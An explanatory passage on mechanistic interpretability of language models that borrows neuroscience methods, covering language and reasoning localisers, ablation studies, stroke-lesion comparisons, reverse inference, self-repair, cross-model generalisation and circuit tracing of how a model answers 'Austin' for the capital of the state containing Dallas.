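The test is a functional localiser, a short scan that identifies a brain region by what it responds to instead of by its position. In the version in Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues' *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (2020), volunteers read sentences such as "Nobody could have predicted the earthquake in this part of the country", one word at a time, at just under half a second per word. They also read lists of pronounceable non-words, such as "bizby" and "midaral". Both tasks involve seeing and reading letters, so subtracting the response to non-words from the response to sentences removes the contribution of vision and basic reading. What remains should come from understanding language. Researchers mark the voxels that respond more to sentences, which lie mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes,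 and call them the language network.

The exact position of these areas differs from person to person, so averaging many brains voxel by voxel blurs them. Researchers therefore run the localiser on each person separately. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (2026) reports that the areas marked within one person were highly consistent across six versions of the task. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* (Tuckute, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster version that shows each word for a fifth of a second.

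Studies of brain damage support calling these areas the language network. People with damage only in these areas have serious trouble with language but can still largely do arithmetic, reason and work out what other people are thinking.

### The localiser in models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave 18 language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words from the human experiments. In place of voxels they used units. A unit here is one entry in the residual stream after one layer. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 entries, which makes

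32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units

For each unit, the researchers compared the average size of its activation on sentences and on non-words. They scored the difference with a t-test, which divides it by its uncertainty, and defined the model's "language network" as the highest-scoring units. In Llama 3 8B, the top 1 percent is about 1,300 units and the top 0.125 percent is about 160.

They then ablated these units in ten models and, for comparison, the same number of randomly chosen units. Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" when the top 1 percent of units were ablated, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when a random 1 percent were. Ablating only the top 0.125 percent lowered scores on three sets of language tests by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

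The human language network responds most to sentences, less to scrambled real words or to nonsense with correct grammar, and least to scrambled non-words. The chosen model units showed a similar pattern on new examples, and they responded more to English than to equations or C++ code.

The localiser does find units that matter, but it is less clear that they share the human language network's most important feature, that people can lose it and keep their other abilities. Peterse (2025), writing for the Swiss university EPFL, quotes one of the researchers, Martin Schrimpf, comparing the damaged models to stroke patients. He suggests that a damaged model "could probably still work well on everything else", though he says the team didn't test this. In the paper itself, AlKhamissi and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing that a model without its language units can't understand its input and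 so can't do any task given in words. A patient who can't follow a spoken question may still manage a written sum, but these models have no other way of receiving a problem. The experiment therefore doesn't establish even half of a double dissociation, because nobody showed that any ability survived the damage.

Random units are also a weak control. The localiser selects units that respond differently to ordinary text and gibberish, and a unit might do so because the model needs it to process any ordinary text. Ablating such units would ruin the model's grammar, arithmetic and all its other abilities.

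### Localisers for reasoning and social thinking

Neuroscientists have localisers for other abilities too. Comparing hard with easy arithmetic identifies the Multiple Demand network, which is active during many kinds of effortful thinking. For theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, volunteers read ten stories in which somebody has a false belief and ten in which a photograph or map is out of date. Both kinds of story involve an incorrect representation of the world, but only in the first kind is it a person's belief.

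AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted both tests and ablated the top 1 percent of units each time. Ablating the arithmetic units did more harm on harder mathematics questions, as expected, in only three of ten models. The social units behaved as expected in four. The language result had held in all ten.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, had more discouraging results. It tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, and added a stricter control by ablating the units that were *least* active during the task. On six benchmarks, ablating the supposedly relevant units did no significantly greater harm than the controls, and on one mathematics benchmark, ablating the least active units did the most harm. Ablating the arithmetic units even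 harmed performance on social questions more than ablating the social units did.

The way the method selects units may be part of the problem. It always picks the top 1 percent, even in a model where no units have anything to do with beliefs. And because it ranks over a hundred thousand units using only twenty stories, many could score high by chance, as in the salmon's brain. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using more varied stories and problems, and looking at activity inside the layers as well as at their output.

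Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, changed the selection rule and got a much clearer result. They wrote pairs of problems that differ in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and scored each MLP neuron by its estimated effect on the answer:

estimated effect = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

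The sensitivity is how much the model's preference for the right answer, 101, over 102 changes when the neuron's activation rises slightly. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the first problem and 0.5 on the second, and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the preference for 101. Its estimated effect is the difference in activation times the sensitivity, or 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. A neuron scores zero if it is very active on both problems to the same degree, or if its activation changes a lot without affecting the answer. A localiser based on activity alone could pick the second kind of neuron.

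Han and colleagues did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9 percent of these neurons on average, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0 percent. The researchers then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with those from the alternative problem and measured the accuracy lost on other tasks.

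| Neurons ablated | Accuracy lost in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

In Han's study, a model could still reason without its language neurons, though it made grammatical errors. This need not contradict the finding that models without language units can do nothing, because the two studies mean different things by language. Most of Han's language tasks test grammar, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject, so the ablation probably removed some grammar and left comprehension intact. Consistent with this, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues found in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* that models use the same units for several kinds of agreement.

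These are double dissociations, and the experiment on the Donkey Kong transistors showed how misleading those can be. But Han and colleagues have evidence which that experiment lacked, because they chose neurons using one task and found that damaging them also impaired other tasks of the same kind.

The neurons may simply track vocabulary, since the social problems all mention people and the physical problems all mention objects. Han and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2, which represents the meanings of these words but fails the reasoning tasks. They found language separated from the rest, but no separation between the three kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 is a useful control, much as a random network is, but it also differs from the six large models in size and training. The evidence for a likeness to the brain is weaker than the evidence for the separation itself. Han and colleagues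 sorted the tasks by what neuroscientists know of each brain network, and nobody has yet tested many of these tasks on people in a scanner.

### Finding networks without choosing a contrast

A localiser can find only what the researcher thought to contrast. Brain researchers have another method, independent component analysis, that starts from the activity alone. Imagine two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different mixture of the voices, and the analysis recovers the voices by searching for source signals that are as statistically independent of each other as possible. In symbols,

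X = A × S

where X is the recordings, S the sources and A the table of how strongly each source reaches each microphone. In fMRI the voxels are the microphones, and a set of voxels that share a strong source counts as a functional network.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied this to the outputs of the MLPs in three models. They extracted ten template networks from a batch of texts and looked for them in new texts. They counted two networks as the same if the number of units they shared, divided by the number in either or both, exceeded 0.2. For example, two networks of 30 units that share ten don't count as the same, because their overlap is 10 ÷ 50, or exactly 0.2.

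Even by this generous standard, the networks recurred much less in bigger models. In total, there were 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in a model with 3 billion parameters and 19 in one with 6 billion. Liu and colleagues think larger models divide processing more finely, so ten components are too few to capture it. That may be right, but they didn't test it, and the counts fit equally well with the networks being less stable in larger models.

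Ablating the networks still had a large effect. GPT-2 sorted news articles by topic with 86 percent accuracy. Ablating a random 15 percent of its units lowered accuracy only to 85 percent, but ablating the ten networks, which together contain less than 2 percent of the units, lowered it to 56 percent. Ablating a single network of 36 units caused nearly all of that drop, while ablating another of 37 made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues also estimate that a model can perform acceptably with only about a tenth of its units, if they are the right ones.

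But impairing a model by ablating units doesn't show what those units do. When Liu and colleagues ablated ten networks in the 3-billion-parameter model, its accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews fell from 84 percent to zero. Guessing would have scored about 50 percent, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers. The ablated units were essential to the model, but the result gives no reason to think they were specialized for sentiment or any other function.

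### Damaged models and stroke patients

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compared damage in language models with stroke damage in people. Its database covers 410 stroke patients with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. The analyses used the 214 who had enough data on a picture-naming test and the 184 who had enough on sentence completion. A patient shown a picture of a sheep might say "goat", an error of meaning, or "sheeb", an error of sound. The researchers trained a program to predict the amount of damage in each of 24 brain regions from a patient's mix of errors.

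They then gave the same tests to a 13-billion-parameter model that can process pictures, after adding random noise to the weights of one layer at a time. By varying the layer, the share of weights and the amount of noise, they produced about 2,000 usable kinds of damage for each test. They fed each damaged model's errors to the program, which predicted a brain lesion as if the model were a patient. They compared this lesion with the real lesions of the five patients with the most similar errors and with those of five random patients. It was closer to the first group in 67.1 percent of cases for picture naming and 68.3 percent for sentence completion, where chance would give 50 percent. The typical improvement in correlation was small, at 0.07 to 0.08.

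A deeper problem with this comparison is that the program learned from the same patients whom the researchers later used for matching. If a model's errors resemble those of five patients, the program will tend to predict a lesion like theirs, whatever caused the errors. An invented list of errors would probably pass too, provided it looked like some patients' lists. So the result shows that damaged models make a roughly human mix of errors, but it gives very little evidence of how the models are organised inside. Errors of meaning and errors of sound led to different predicted lesions, as they do in people, but Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that the program may have inherited this pattern from the human data. Two of them also have ownership interests in companies that hold patents on the method.

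The differences from patients may be more informative. Damaged models made far fewer sound errors than patients, presumably because they process text as tokens and never have to assemble words from sounds. Errors of meaning were most common after damage to the middle layers. Fridriksson and colleagues propose testing which layers to damage to reproduce a particular patient's errors. If patients with different impairments consistently matched different layers, that would be evidence about the model's internal workings.

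### From activity to function

All these studies have to infer what a part does from a pattern of activity. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack examined the most tempting version of this step, called reverse inference, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). Reverse inference concludes that because a region is active, the person must be engaged in the mental process that people associate with it. Pictures of frightened faces, for example, reliably activate the amygdala. But learning, surprise and attention activate it too, as *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (2025) points out, so an active amygdala doesn't show that someone is afraid.

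How weak the inference is depends on how selective the region is and how common the process is. Here is an example with a language model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts require arithmetic, and a certain unit is active on 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the others:

- arithmetic prompts with the unit active: 100 × 0.8 = 80
- other prompts with the unit active: 900 × 0.2 = 180

The unit is active on 260 prompts, and only 80 of them, or 31 percent, involve arithmetic. Someone who infers arithmetic from the unit's activity will be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The activity is still evidence of arithmetic, since it raises the probability from 10 percent to 31 percent. If the unit were active on only 1 percent of the prompts without arithmetic, the probability would be 80 out of 89, or 90 percent.

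A localiser experiment can hide the problem because it usually shows equal numbers of both kinds of item. With 500 arithmetic prompts and 500 others, the same unselective unit would be active on 400 of the arithmetic prompts and 100 of the others, so inferring arithmetic from its activity would look 80 percent reliable. In ordinary use, where arithmetic is rarer, that inference would be wrong most of the time.

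Poldrack concluded that reverse inference isn't deductively valid but can provide some information, and he used a large database of imaging studies to estimate how much. Some readers took him to have ruled it out. *When fixing problems kills personal development* (2023), an fMRI study that relies on reverse inference, calls that reading too pessimistic. Henson (2006) described a complementary approach, forward inference, in which researchers use qualitatively different patterns of brain activity to decide between theories. The overlap analysis by Han and colleagues is close to this. A theory based on the brain predicted that arithmetic and computer code would share more neurons with each other than with physical reasoning, and they did.

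Selectivity is easier to measure in language models than in brains. Neuroscientists have to estimate a region's selectivity from whatever experiments others happened to run, whereas interpretability researchers can run a model on millions of ordinary passages and count how often a unit is active with and without the process in question. Someone still has to decide which passages involve the process, but the rates in the example don't have to be guesses.

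### Information that is present, information that is used, and what a part does

Better counting doesn't show whether the model uses the activity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate three claims that are easy to confuse. Information is present in a part of a model if someone can read it out. It is used if later computation in the model depends on it. A part's role is the operation it performs.

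In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorise the object. Likewise, language models can encode grammatical properties that they don't need for their task.

The language network in models passes the first two tests. Its units distinguish sentences from non-words, and ablating them makes models write gibberish. But ablation could have this effect whether the units work out grammar, retrieve the meanings of words, or just keep the residual stream within the range that later layers can handle.

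To find what a group of units does, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the supposed operation and working out what else should follow from it, including what should *not* change. Suppose the units record whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Replacing their activations on "The key" with those from "The keys" should then change the predicted next word from "is" to "are", but the model should still represent the sentence as being about a key.

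Hu and colleagues also argue that the choice of what to study, whether neurons, features or larger patterns, is itself a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode what task an animal was doing after excluding every individually selective cell, so a search for selective cells would have missed much of the information. They add that after finding the roles of several parts, researchers still need to work out how the parts depend on each other, and then which aspects of the mechanism hold under other conditions. Each of these steps also depends on the choice of measurement.

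### When other parts compensate

Ablation has its own difficulty because the rest of the system reacts to it. Hu and colleagues cite a study of zebra finches by Otchy and colleagues. Suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupted the birds' singing at once. When the experimenters permanently destroyed the region, the birds sang badly for a while and then recovered. The birds could therefore sing without the region, but silencing it had disrupted downstream circuits that needed time to adjust.

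In language models, compensation happens immediately. Rushing and Nanda studied attention heads, the units into which each layer's attention is divided. When they ablated a head, later parts of the model partly made up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. The amount of repair varied from input to input. The later parts respond differently because their input has changed. The model's weights stay the same, so it isn't learning to compensate as the birds may have done.

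For example, suppose head A adds 3 points to the score of the right answer and a later head B adds 1. If B adds 3 whenever A is missing, then:

| | From A | From B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| A ablated | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A ablated, B held at its normal value | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary ablation suggests that A contributes 1 point, although it was contributing 3. Holding B at its normal value reveals the difference, but a neuroscientist could hardly do that to everything downstream of a lesion. Both numbers are correct, and researchers need to say which they mean. The smaller is how much worse the model does without A, and the larger is how much A contributes when the model is intact.

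Combining interventions can reveal how the parts are organised. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a region of the mouse brain that maintains a plan for a movement during a delay. When the experimenters briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, they disrupted its activity, but it quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the delay ended. Apparently each side can maintain the plan alone and restore it in the other.

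### One patient or many

A researcher who has done all this properly in one model still has to ask whether the result holds for other models. Neuropsychology, the study of the mind through brain damage, has an old dispute over a version of this question. In the 1980s Alfonso Caramazza argued that researchers should draw conclusions about the normal mind from single patients and not from group averages.

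He starts from the fact that a stroke is an uncontrolled experiment. Nobody knows in advance which mental component it has damaged, so researchers have to infer this from what the patient can and can't do. Two patients with the same diagnosis may have damage to different components. If one patient names 90 percent of objects but only 50 percent of actions, and the other does the reverse, the group average is 70 percent for both categories, which hides the difference between the patients. Averaging is safe only if the patients have the same underlying damage. To establish that, a researcher must analyse each of them individually, and by then the average adds nothing. A single patient can also refute a theory, if no damage to the components it proposes could produce that patient's pattern of errors.

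Caramazza's argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that all healthy people share the same basic mental organisation, since otherwise findings from one patient would apply only to that patient. The second is that damage removes components without creating new ones.

Defenders of group studies doubted that single cases could support such strong conclusions. A patient may have been unusual before the stroke. Striking cases can also arise by chance. If a clinic screens 200 patients for a gap between two abilities, and 1 percent would pass its threshold by luck, it should expect two such cases. Questions about anatomy are also hard to answer without groups. A stroke destroys whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied, so it takes many patients with partly overlapping damage to work out which region matters. The language localiser is a sensible compromise, because researchers find the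 network in each person separately and then compare the results across people.

Much of the case for group studies does not apply to language models, because a researcher can repeat a test on an identical copy and ablate one part at a time. But Caramazza's assumptions also look weaker for models. Because of self-repair, ablating one part can also change how the others work. Models also differ in size, architecture, training data and initial random weights, so there is less reason to expect them all to be organised alike.

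### From one model to another

None of this matters to someone who only wants to understand a particular model, perhaps because millions of people use it. But most interpretability researchers hope for general findings, argues Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. He points out that they rarely say which other models a finding should apply to, or what would count as finding the same mechanism there. The number of an attention head is no help, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. He proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models could correspond:

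| Kind of correspondence | What the two models would share |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some part of each does the same job |
| Positional | The parts lie in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Developmental | The parts appear at a similar point in training |
| Relational | The parts connect to other parts in the same way |
| Configurational | The parts occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights or activations |

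Trott considers only the functional kind strictly necessary, but the others make it more convincing that two mechanisms are the same. Induction heads in different models are alike in several of these ways. When text contains "Juana Lopez" and later "Juana" again, an induction head helps the model predict "Lopez" by finding the earlier "Juana" and attending to what came next. Such heads occur in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths, and form at similar stages of training. They also work with an earlier head that attends to the previous token.

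Trott tested two of the five on heads of this simpler, previous-token kind. He used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size came in nine versions, trained on the same data from different random starting points, and he examined each version at 16 stages of training. He gave every head a score R, the average share of its attention that goes from each token to the one just before:

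R = (sum of the attention from each token to its predecessor) ÷ (number of tokens − 1)

In a four-token sentence with shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, for instance, R is 2.4 ÷ 3 = 0.8.

In all four model sizes, strong previous-token heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more sharply, and their best heads scored higher. The heads' position was much less predictable than their timing. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others, though the versions differed only in their random start. Across sizes, the heads tended only loosely towards the middle layers.

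Trott acknowledges that this was close to the easiest possible case, since the models came from one family, had the same training data and were tested on a very simple behaviour. He also measured only where the heads attend, not what the model does with the result, so even the functional match is unproven. If exact position doesn't carry over even in this case, a claim that some ability resides in a given layer of GPT-2 probably applies only to GPT-2.

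Broader patterns seem to be more consistent across models. Han and colleagues found that largely the same tasks shared neurons in all six large models, which came from four families (average rank correlation 0.70), even though the neurons themselves can't be matched one to one. Trott notes that the prompt could be treated as another source of variation, since a mechanism might not carry over between prompts even within a single model.

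## Tracing one answer: the capital of the state containing Dallas

The localiser studies averaged a model's activity over hundreds of sentences. Researchers can also follow one model through a single prediction. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a good language model continues with "Austin". It might do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Or training on many similar sentences might have linked "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin". We can't tell which happened from the answer alone, because it is the same either way.

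In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a method for tracing how a language model reaches an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explained the method and tested it mostly on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, and used the Dallas prompt as its introductory example. Goodfire's study of years in GPT-2 also used this method.

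### Replacing the MLPs

The method starts by replacing the model's MLPs with a transcoder. Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder, and the one for Haiku has 30 million features.

Each feature has an encoder, which reads the residual stream at one layer. If x is the stream there, then

activation = JumpReLU(encoder weights · x)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. JumpReLU keeps the result if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

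A decoder turns the activation into output. In an ordinary transcoder, a feature contributes only to the output of the MLP in its own layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, it has separate decoder weights for its own layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP in layer 10, for example, is a sum over all the features in layers 1 to 10:

predicted output of layer 10 = Σ (activation × decoder weights for layer 10)

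Training adjusts all these weights to make a two-part loss as small as possible:

loss = Σ (true MLP output − predicted MLP output)² + λ × Σ tanh(c × size of decoder weights × activation)

The first sum runs over the layers and penalises inaccurate predictions, while the second runs over the features and penalises using too many at once. Tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a clearly active feature adds about 1 to the penalty however strong it is, and the penalty roughly counts the active features. The constant c sets how quickly the curve levels off, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. The Haiku transcoder averaged 235 active features per token, fewer than one in 100,000, with a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model did better, with 88 active features and an error of about 11.5 percent.

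Features that write to many layers make the final diagram shorter. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which it should continue with "Denmark". With ordinary transcoders, they found a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer, and the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter diagram is much easier to read, but the transcoder has a different structure from the model it imitates.

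### A copy that is exact on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the transcoder and left the attention layers unchanged. With the largest transcoder, the replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original's 50 percent of the time. The test was harder than ordinary text because they kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. But a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of these tokens is not a reliable guide to how the original works, and errors in one layer carry into the next.

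They therefore build a corrected copy, called the local replacement model, for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the transcoder's error at each layer and token position. If an entry in an MLP's output should be 5.0 and the transcoder gives 4.2, they add the missing 0.8 as a constant. These corrections appear in the final diagram as error nodes, which have arrows going out but none coming in, and which nobody can interpret.

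The researchers also freeze the attention patterns: they record how much each position attends to every other in the original run and keep those numbers fixed. They do the same with the factors the model uses to rescale its activations between layers.

The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is no evidence that the transcoder is good, because the error nodes would produce it even if the transcoder always output zeros. A better test is how much of the answer passes through features. The replacement score measures this as the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that passes through no error nodes. For one prompt that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, the 18-layer model's graph scored 0.61, compared with 0.37 for ordinary transcoders with the same number of features.

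Progress since then has been gradual. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a design in which all layers share a fixed total of active features. It beat a version with a separate limit for each layer by 0.04 on the same score. Others question whether the features are necessary. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons made worse replacements, but their test discarded the weakly active ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes replacement models made from a few active neurons plus a small learned correction, which matched the original model's output probabilities more closely than transcoders did.

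### Drawing the diagram

Once the attention patterns and rescaling factors are fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum. An attribution graph draws one arrow for each term in that sum:

strength of arrow = activation of source feature × connection weight

The connection weight adds up all the direct routes from the source's output to the target's encoder, either along the residual stream or through attention heads that carry that output to another position. Routes through other features count as separate arrows. The connection weights depend partly on this prompt because the attention patterns come from it.

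Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has two inputs. A "Texas" feature has an activation of 2.0 and a connection weight of 0.5, and a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 1.0 and a weight of 0.3. The Austin feature then receives

2.0 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.3 = 1.3

This total is called the pre-activation, because JumpReLU has not yet been applied. If the threshold is 1.1, the Austin feature is active at 1.3. The "say a capital" feature supplied only 0.3 of that, or 23 percent, but without it the total would be 1.0 and the Austin feature would be off. The arrows correctly divide up the total in this run, but an arrow's share isn't the same as the activation that would be lost without it.

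Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To prune them, the researchers estimate how much each node influences the answer along all paths. They convert the strengths of the arrows entering each node to shares that add up to 1, ignoring whether the arrows are positive or negative, and multiply the shares along each path. "Texas" supplies 77 percent of the input to the Austin feature. If that feature supplies 40 percent of the input to the answer, the path contributes 0.77 × 0.40, or about 0.31. The researchers keep the nodes that together account for roughly 80 percent of the influence. This typically leaves one node in ten and one arrow in 500, which is still often hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

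People do the last step by hand. They read passages in which a feature fires, label the feature, and group features that play a similar part into a "supernode". They group features partly for tidiness and partly because a single feature is often narrower than the concept of interest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

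Grouping also involves judgement. One feature in the "Texas" group responds to text about law and government in Texas, and it belongs there only because the legal part seems irrelevant to this prompt. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) lists other features from a graph of nearly the same prompt, including one for "capital" in the financial sense and one that promotes the word "governor". A diagram with half a dozen boxes leaves most of this out. Lindsey and colleagues did at least fix their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. More recent work, such as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) and *ADAG* (2026), automates part of this work.

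### From Dallas to Austin

In the finished diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate "say Austin" features. Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which also activate the "say Austin" features. Haiku therefore appears to work out the state and the kind of answer wanted separately, then combine them.

The diagram also contains the shortcut, in which some "Dallas" features have positive connections to the answer "Austin" without going through "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does real two-step reasoning and also uses the shortcut.

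These findings describe the copy, so the researchers tested them on Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting its activation to a negative multiple of the normal value. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting "capital" reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku continued with words that aren't capitals.

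Inhibiting "Dallas" and inhibiting "capital", in separate interventions, give a double dissociation. This is better evidence than the dissociation from the Donkey Kong transistors, because the diagram had predicted which groups would be affected and the model's wrong answers were of the kind the diagram implied. General damage would not be expected to make the model name another state's capital.

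In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues swapped one state for another inside the model. They first replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt, drew a second graph and found a "California" group of features where "Texas" had been. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, this swap wouldn't have produced California's capital.

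The swap doesn't show how much each route contributes without intervention. The prompt still contained "Dallas", so any shortcut presumably still favoured "Austin" but was outweighed by the strong intervention. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that setting features to zero is often too weak to change the answer, and that features from another prompt often need much higher activations than they normally reach. On the Dallas prompt, the swaps that needed the strongest interventions brought in places that aren't US states. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, and that the rest counteracts the change.

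### Is the shortcut real?

The path through "Texas" is more trustworthy than the shortcut beside it, because training a cross-layer transcoder can produce a shortcut that the model doesn't use. Suppose the model goes from Dallas to Texas in an early layer and from Texas to Austin in a later one. The transcoder has to reproduce the output of both layers, but its "Dallas" feature can write "Austin" directly to the later layer. The sparsity penalty favors this because it is lower for one active feature than for two.

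*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that this happened in a small artificial network for logical operations, where the researchers knew the real circuit. The transcoder still predicted the network's behaviour, but it replaced the real circuit of several steps with a sum of single steps. In real language models, cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour, but this evidence is only preliminary.

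The direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" could therefore be an artifact of the transcoder. The path through "Texas" is less doubtful, because it appeared despite the transcoder's tendency to flatten such paths, and the swap supports it independently. The direct link would be more credible if it also appeared with ordinary transcoders, which can't write to later layers.

### How well the diagram predicts interventions

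Some of the agreement between a diagram and an intervention is guaranteed. When Ameisen and colleagues change a feature, they hold the MLP outputs fixed over a chosen range of layers, apart from the change itself. Within that range, the effect of one feature on the next follows from the same weights they used to draw the arrow. A fall in "Texas" after inhibiting "Dallas" may therefore only repeat the original calculation. The real test is the effect further along, on "say Austin" and above all on the model's answer. Even there, the researchers have some freedom, because they typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect.

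They also ran a broader check, ablating every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and comparing the measured effects on later features with the influence that the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs put the effects in the right order. Ameisen and colleagues don't say which model they used for this figure, but the evaluations around it used the 18-layer one. This is a good result for such a complicated system, but the comparison ignored signs, so an arrow could still have scored well if it predicted that a feature would be excited when it was really inhibited.

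On the 18-layer model, the researchers disturbed the same feature in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared how the activations changed. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would give 1). The differences grew over the following layers, especially in the size of the changes. Larger dictionaries, which reproduce the model's activations more accurately, were if anything slightly worse at matching the original model's changes. So a transcoder can get better at reproducing a layer's output without better reproducing how the model responds to a change.

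Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which replaces a curve with a simpler one that matches it near a chosen point. Take the curve x² and the point x = 3. The simplest useful approximation is the straight line

9 + 6 × (x − 3)

At x = 3, the line and the curve both give 9. At 3.1, the line gives 9.6 and the curve 9.61. At 5, the line gives 21 and the curve 25.

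The Dallas graph is exact only for the Dallas prompt. If "Dallas" is changed to "Oakland", the graph's error terms and attention patterns still come from the old prompt, so Lindsey and colleagues had to draw a second graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same method, also claims a match only for the given input. Forcing a feature on or off also changes the activations from those of the original prompt, and the experiments that confirm the graphs often require large changes.

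The arrows also have no error bars. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the transcoder's approximation error isn't carried through to the calculated influences. A researcher can see that a path passes partly through error nodes, but not how inaccurate the influence shown by an arrow between two well-labelled features might be.

### What frozen attention hides

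For some prompts, the graph leaves out the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues give this example: "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph correctly attributes this to the earlier word "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the model picked that word out of all the others. Induction heads pick it because it followed "Aunt" the first time. The graph misses this step because it takes the attention pattern as given.

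In another case, the missing step is harder to guess. Asked in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answered "B". The graph traces this answer to features active on the letter B in the question, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases like these, their graphs are essentially useless.

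The Dallas graph has the same gap, though it matters less there. Attention has to carry information about Texas from the word "Dallas" to the end of the prompt. The graph shows what information was carried, but not why the heads attended to "Dallas".

Four months later Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supplied much of what was missing. An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current position and another called a key at each earlier position. The more closely a key matches the query, the higher that position's score and the more the head attends to it. Queries and keys both come from the residual stream, so if the stream at each position is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features. With features q1 and q2 at the current position and k1 and k2 at an earlier one,

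score = (q1 with k1) + (q1 with k2) + (q2 with k1) + (q2 with k2)

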